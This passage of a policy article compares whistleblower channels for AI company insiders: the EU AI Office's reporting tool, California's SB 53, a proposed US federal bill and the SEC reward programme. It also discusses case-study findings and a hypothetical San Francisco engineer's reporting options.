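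### Can the AI Office handle the reports and protect its sources?

Published staff figures for the AI Office differ, probably because they measure different things. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July, and the New York Times reported about 40 in the AI safety unit in September, according to the October issue of Uuk's newsletter. These are probably the same unit, and a few new recruits or rounding could explain the difference. McNeil wrote that the Office was expanding by "an additional 38 people" to monitor companies. This number may describe much the same team, so it would be a mistake to add it to the others and conclude that more than 70 people check models.

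By any of these counts, the team is small for the companies it supervises. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. According to an open letter to EU leaders, described in the November issue of Uuk's newsletter, the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves, and the EU should build the capacity to verify it. The team also has to check each tip, so a report that names the model, the dates and the relevant documents is more likely to be followed up than a general warning that would take months to investigate.

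A successful case also creates a risk for the source, because a company facing a fine has the right to see the evidence against it. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, this right begins when the company receives the preliminary findings. The company can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents on the file without redactions, but must not share the contents with the company. In exceptional cases, the Commission can redact a document for them too, or withhold it entirely, if the harm of disclosure to the party that submitted it would outweigh the document's value to the defence.

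These rules were not written with whistleblowers in mind. Under one provision, people who voluntarily supply documents for proceedings agree that the Commission may grant access to those documents. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's promise to ask for consent before it shares identifying information. The provision may not apply to a tip that arrived before proceedings began, and a confidential source could argue that their identity is confidential information, but the regulation doesn't settle either point. The AI Office can avoid much of the problem by using the tip only as a lead. If it requests the same audit from the company, it can cite the company's copy and keep the engineer's out of the findings.

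The engineer should still say in the report which details could identify them, and keep checking the inbox after the first feedback arrives. The Commission may ask a source to mark what is confidential, and may treat the material as not confidential if the source doesn't respond. If the Commission decides to disclose something the source wanted to keep secret, the source has one week to object.

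## How did whistleblower advocates judge the tool, and how does it compare with American law?

Two advocacy groups welcomed the tool on the day it opened. AIWI called the launch "excellent news" and said the channel was the first in the world for people who work in AI. In AIWI's 2025 survey, an insider at a leading AI company had asked for a channel where sharing information was certain to be "both authorized and appropriate". AIWI, which had advised on the drafting, praised the confidentiality terms but noted that legal protection was still months away, that people outside the EU would not get it, and that the AI Office had yet to prove it could enforce the Act. Of these limits, only the delay in legal protection has clearly ended.

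AIWI also expected that companies would have to teach their staff about the tool and would improve their internal channels as a result. This looks optimistic, since the Code of Practice only suggests that companies publicise their own policies.

Blueprint for Free Speech, which had campaigned for such a channel, urged other countries to copy the AI Office's tool. The group wants external channels to be comprehensive, accessible, anonymous and staffed by people who understand the technology, and said that California's SB 53 "does not meet this standard". Blueprint wrongly suggested that the AI Office would gain powers in August 2026 to protect people from retaliation. That protection comes from national laws and courts.

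Few others have publicly judged the tool, even since August 2026. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that experts welcomed the Commission's openness about the gap in protection, but it names only Koch, AIWI's founder. Both groups based their praise on the tool's written terms, because nobody had used it when they commented.

### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts the governor had asked for advice, had named whistleblower protection as a key way to make AI companies more transparent.

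The law applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify as frontier developers, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI.

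The strongest protection is for "covered employees", whom the California Legislature defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees must rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53, but not warnings about dangers that break no law.

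It isn't clear who is covered. LawAI thinks the definition could include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. An article in Tech Policy Press calls the definition "unprecedented". Contractors generally have no protection under either law, although AI companies often hire them to test models for safety.

A catastrophic risk must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. As LawAI points out, a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and neither would a cyberattack that a person directed, whatever its scale.

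Covered employees can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports and gives monthly updates to the person who made the report. The company's officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report, see the reports and responses every quarter.

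SB 53 guarantees anonymity only for reports made inside the company, where a person is probably easiest to identify. LawAI warns that companies may be able to work out who reported, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. SB 53 sets no rules on anonymity or confidentiality for reports to the Attorney General, though it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. Blueprint for Free Speech was right to prefer the EU tool on anonymity.

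California's remedies compare better. An employee must first show that the report contributed to the employer's action against them. The employer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. The Directive shifts the burden to the employer sooner but does not set such a high standard of proof. A Californian court can also order temporary relief that remains in force during an appeal, and award legal fees to an employee who wins. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is too little to deter a large AI company.

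California's Attorney General can pass reports to other state bodies or the federal government, and can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation of their transparency duties. LawAI sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to step in when a danger involves no breach of the law. From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual summary of covered employees' reports, with identifying details removed. These summaries should show how much people use the Californian route, while nobody outside the AI Office can yet tell how much people use the EU tool.

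SB 53 does have one advantage, because it protects covered employees in California who warn of a catastrophic risk without identifying any breach. The AI Office invites reports about dangers that may break no rule, but the Directive's protections are for people who report breaches.

### The federal bill and the threat to state law

The United States has no general federal whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. The law offered him little help, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

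Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI workers their own federal protection. According to *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), a review by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law, security failures that might let someone acquire the technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal, and say its defining feature is that it protects people who warn of such a danger even when the company has broken no law. Koch is a co-author, so this too is an advocate's judgement. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, and it would stop companies from using contracts to force disputes into private arbitration.

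Grassley introduced the bill with five co-sponsors from both parties on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed no further action in June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described the bill and the amendment as proposals, and there is no sign that either has become law since.

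Other proposals in Congress could weaken or replace SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the leading state rules on whistleblowers into national ones. The same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, and the House referred it to committee. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). None of these appears to have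 passed, so SB 53 still applies.

The Trump administration is also challenging state AI laws in court. The Justice Department set up a task force for this in January 2026, and in April it joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that this was the only state AI law named in President Trump's 2025 executive order. There is no sign of a similar federal lawsuit against SB 53.

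Whistleblower groups support the Grassley bill but oppose giving up state laws in exchange for it. In a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), they argue that if Congress removed the state rules, insiders would have fewer violations to report and less reason to expect enforcement. The argument is strongest for ordinary employees in California, whose protection depends on there being a law that the company could break. It would be weaker if Congress replaced the state rules with a federal law that kept the same duties and enforced them nationally.

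### The SEC programme

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays people whose tips lead to large penalties 10% to 30% of the money. People outside the United States are also eligible, and according to AIWI they received 20% of the rewards in 2021. Cleary Gottlieb reported in January 2026 that the Trump administration had continued to use whistleblower award programmes.

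The SEC does not enforce AI safety rules, but it could act if an AI company materially misled its investors, for example by claiming to have run safety tests that it had skipped. Few people who report to the SEC should expect a reward. It received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people, though awards often concern tips from earlier years, so these figures give only a rough success rate.

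The table compares the four arrangements:

| | EU tool and Directive | SB 53 | Federal AI bill (proposed) | SEC programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | People with a professional link to a provider; legal protection depends on EU countries' laws | Employees who handle serious safety risks; others only for legal violations | Current and former employees and contractors | Individuals in any country |
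| What they can report | Breaches of the AI Act; the tool also accepts other dangers | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Violations of federal law, serious dangers and security failures | Violations of securities law |
| Anonymity | Yes, with a two-way inbox | Guaranteed only in large developers' internal channels | No dedicated channel | Yes, through a lawyer |
| Protection | Ban on retaliation; immunity for necessary disclosures | Ban on retaliation; temporary court orders; legal fees | Ban on retaliation; no forced arbitration | Ban on retaliation against people who report to the SEC |
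| Rewards | None | None | None | 10% to 30% of the penalty |
| Who receives the report | AI Office | Attorney General, federal authorities or the company | Federal government or the company | SEC |

### What 30 earlier cases suggest

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked at past whistleblowers to work out what an AI programme would need. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases spanned 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each one, they spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes collecting details from interviews, news reports and academic work.

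At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, though many also had other motives. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% had their careers harmed. The ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear. Half first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% had gone outside it by their final report. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

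The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show what separates them from people who failed or stayed silent. It also favours famous cases, most of them American. Only four of the 30 people sought anonymity, but someone who stays anonymous is less likely to appear on a list of well-known whistleblowers. That share is therefore a poor guide to how many users of the AI Office's tool will want to hide their names.

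Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower programme offer rewards, protection, anonymity, enough staff and good advice. Of these, the tool does best on anonymity. Formal protection is now good for people working in the EU but largely absent for those elsewhere.

The AI Office's staffing is harder to judge without knowing how many reports arrive. Critics call the SEC programme understaffed because it has 30 to 50 people for tens of thousands of tips a year. The AI Office has three people to receive reports and a small technical team to investigate them. Three people may be enough to receive a few dozen reports a year, but not thousands.

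The AI Office helps people decide whether the tool is the right channel, but it cannot act as their lawyer, and AIWI tells people to consult a lawyer before they report. Beri and Baker also recommend publicity and mandatory training, so that people know a programme exists. SB 53 does better at informing people, because it requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights.

The tool pays no rewards, though there is a reasonable case for them. An AI engineer who reports may lose a very well-paid career in an industry where many people know one another. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report. If the Commission fined a company €300 million, a reward on the SEC's scale would be between €30 million and €90 million.

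The usual objections to rewards are that they attract false reports and weaken people's moral reasons for coming forward. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm if the authority rarely acts on them, and that the evidence on moral motives is mixed. The first reply works better for a large agency than for the AI Office, where sorting through bad tips would take time away from investigating good ones. Beri and Baker also warn that very generous rewards could make companies resist other rules, such as audits.

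Rewards based on fines also suit reports of fraud better than reports of safety problems. The AI Office may want to hear about a weakness early enough for the company to fix it, and then there might be no fine to share. Someone hoping for a large reward could have a reason to delay reporting. The 30 cases don't show whether rewards would help, since only four of the people used a legal process that might have paid them. For now, more staff would probably help the AI Office more than rewards would.

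### An engineer in San Francisco

Suppose an engineer works in San Francisco, under a Californian contract, for a large developer whose model is on sale in the EU. In its published safety plan, the company promises to test for dangerous biological capabilities before each release. The engineer learns that the company skipped the test but told investors it had been done.

The engineer can use the tool to report this to the AI Office confidentially or anonymously. The office is a specialist regulator that can demand the test records and fine the company. The AI Act requires evaluation of models with systemic risk, so the report would concern a duty that the office enforces.

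But if the employer finds out, the Directive will not usually protect someone with a Californian contract. The engineer would also lack the Directive's defence against a lawsuit for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. SB 53 would not protect the engineer either, because its list of people and authorities who can receive a protected report includes no foreign regulator. Section 1102.5 is aimed at violations of American law, so a breach of the AI Act alone would probably not count.

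A report to California's Attorney General would give the engineer firmer legal protection. A large developer that fails to follow its own published safety plan violates SB 53. If the engineer is a covered employee, SB 53 protects the report directly. If not, section 1102.5 should protect it, because the report concerns a violation of state law. A contractor doing the same job would probably have neither protection, unless a court decided the contractor was really an employee.

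The engineer could also report the false statement to the SEC, which might bring protection and perhaps a reward but requires a separate procedure. AIWI says that a report to the AI Office does not automatically forfeit SEC protection, and advises people to see a lawyer first. The Grassley bill could protect people who warn the federal government about serious dangers, even where the company had broken no law, but the engineer cannot rely on it unless it becomes law.

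The engineer's safest course would be to take legal advice, report to the Attorney General and, if the lawyer agrees, the SEC, and only then decide whether to use the tool. Reporting to the American authorities does not make the European report safe, because the employer could say it dismissed the engineer for sending confidential documents to Brussels and would have done so even without the protected reports. Under SB 53 the employer would need clear and convincing evidence of this, but a record of the documents leaving the company might provide it. The engineer could reduce this risk by reporting anonymously without attachments, and could still tell the AI Office which test records to request.
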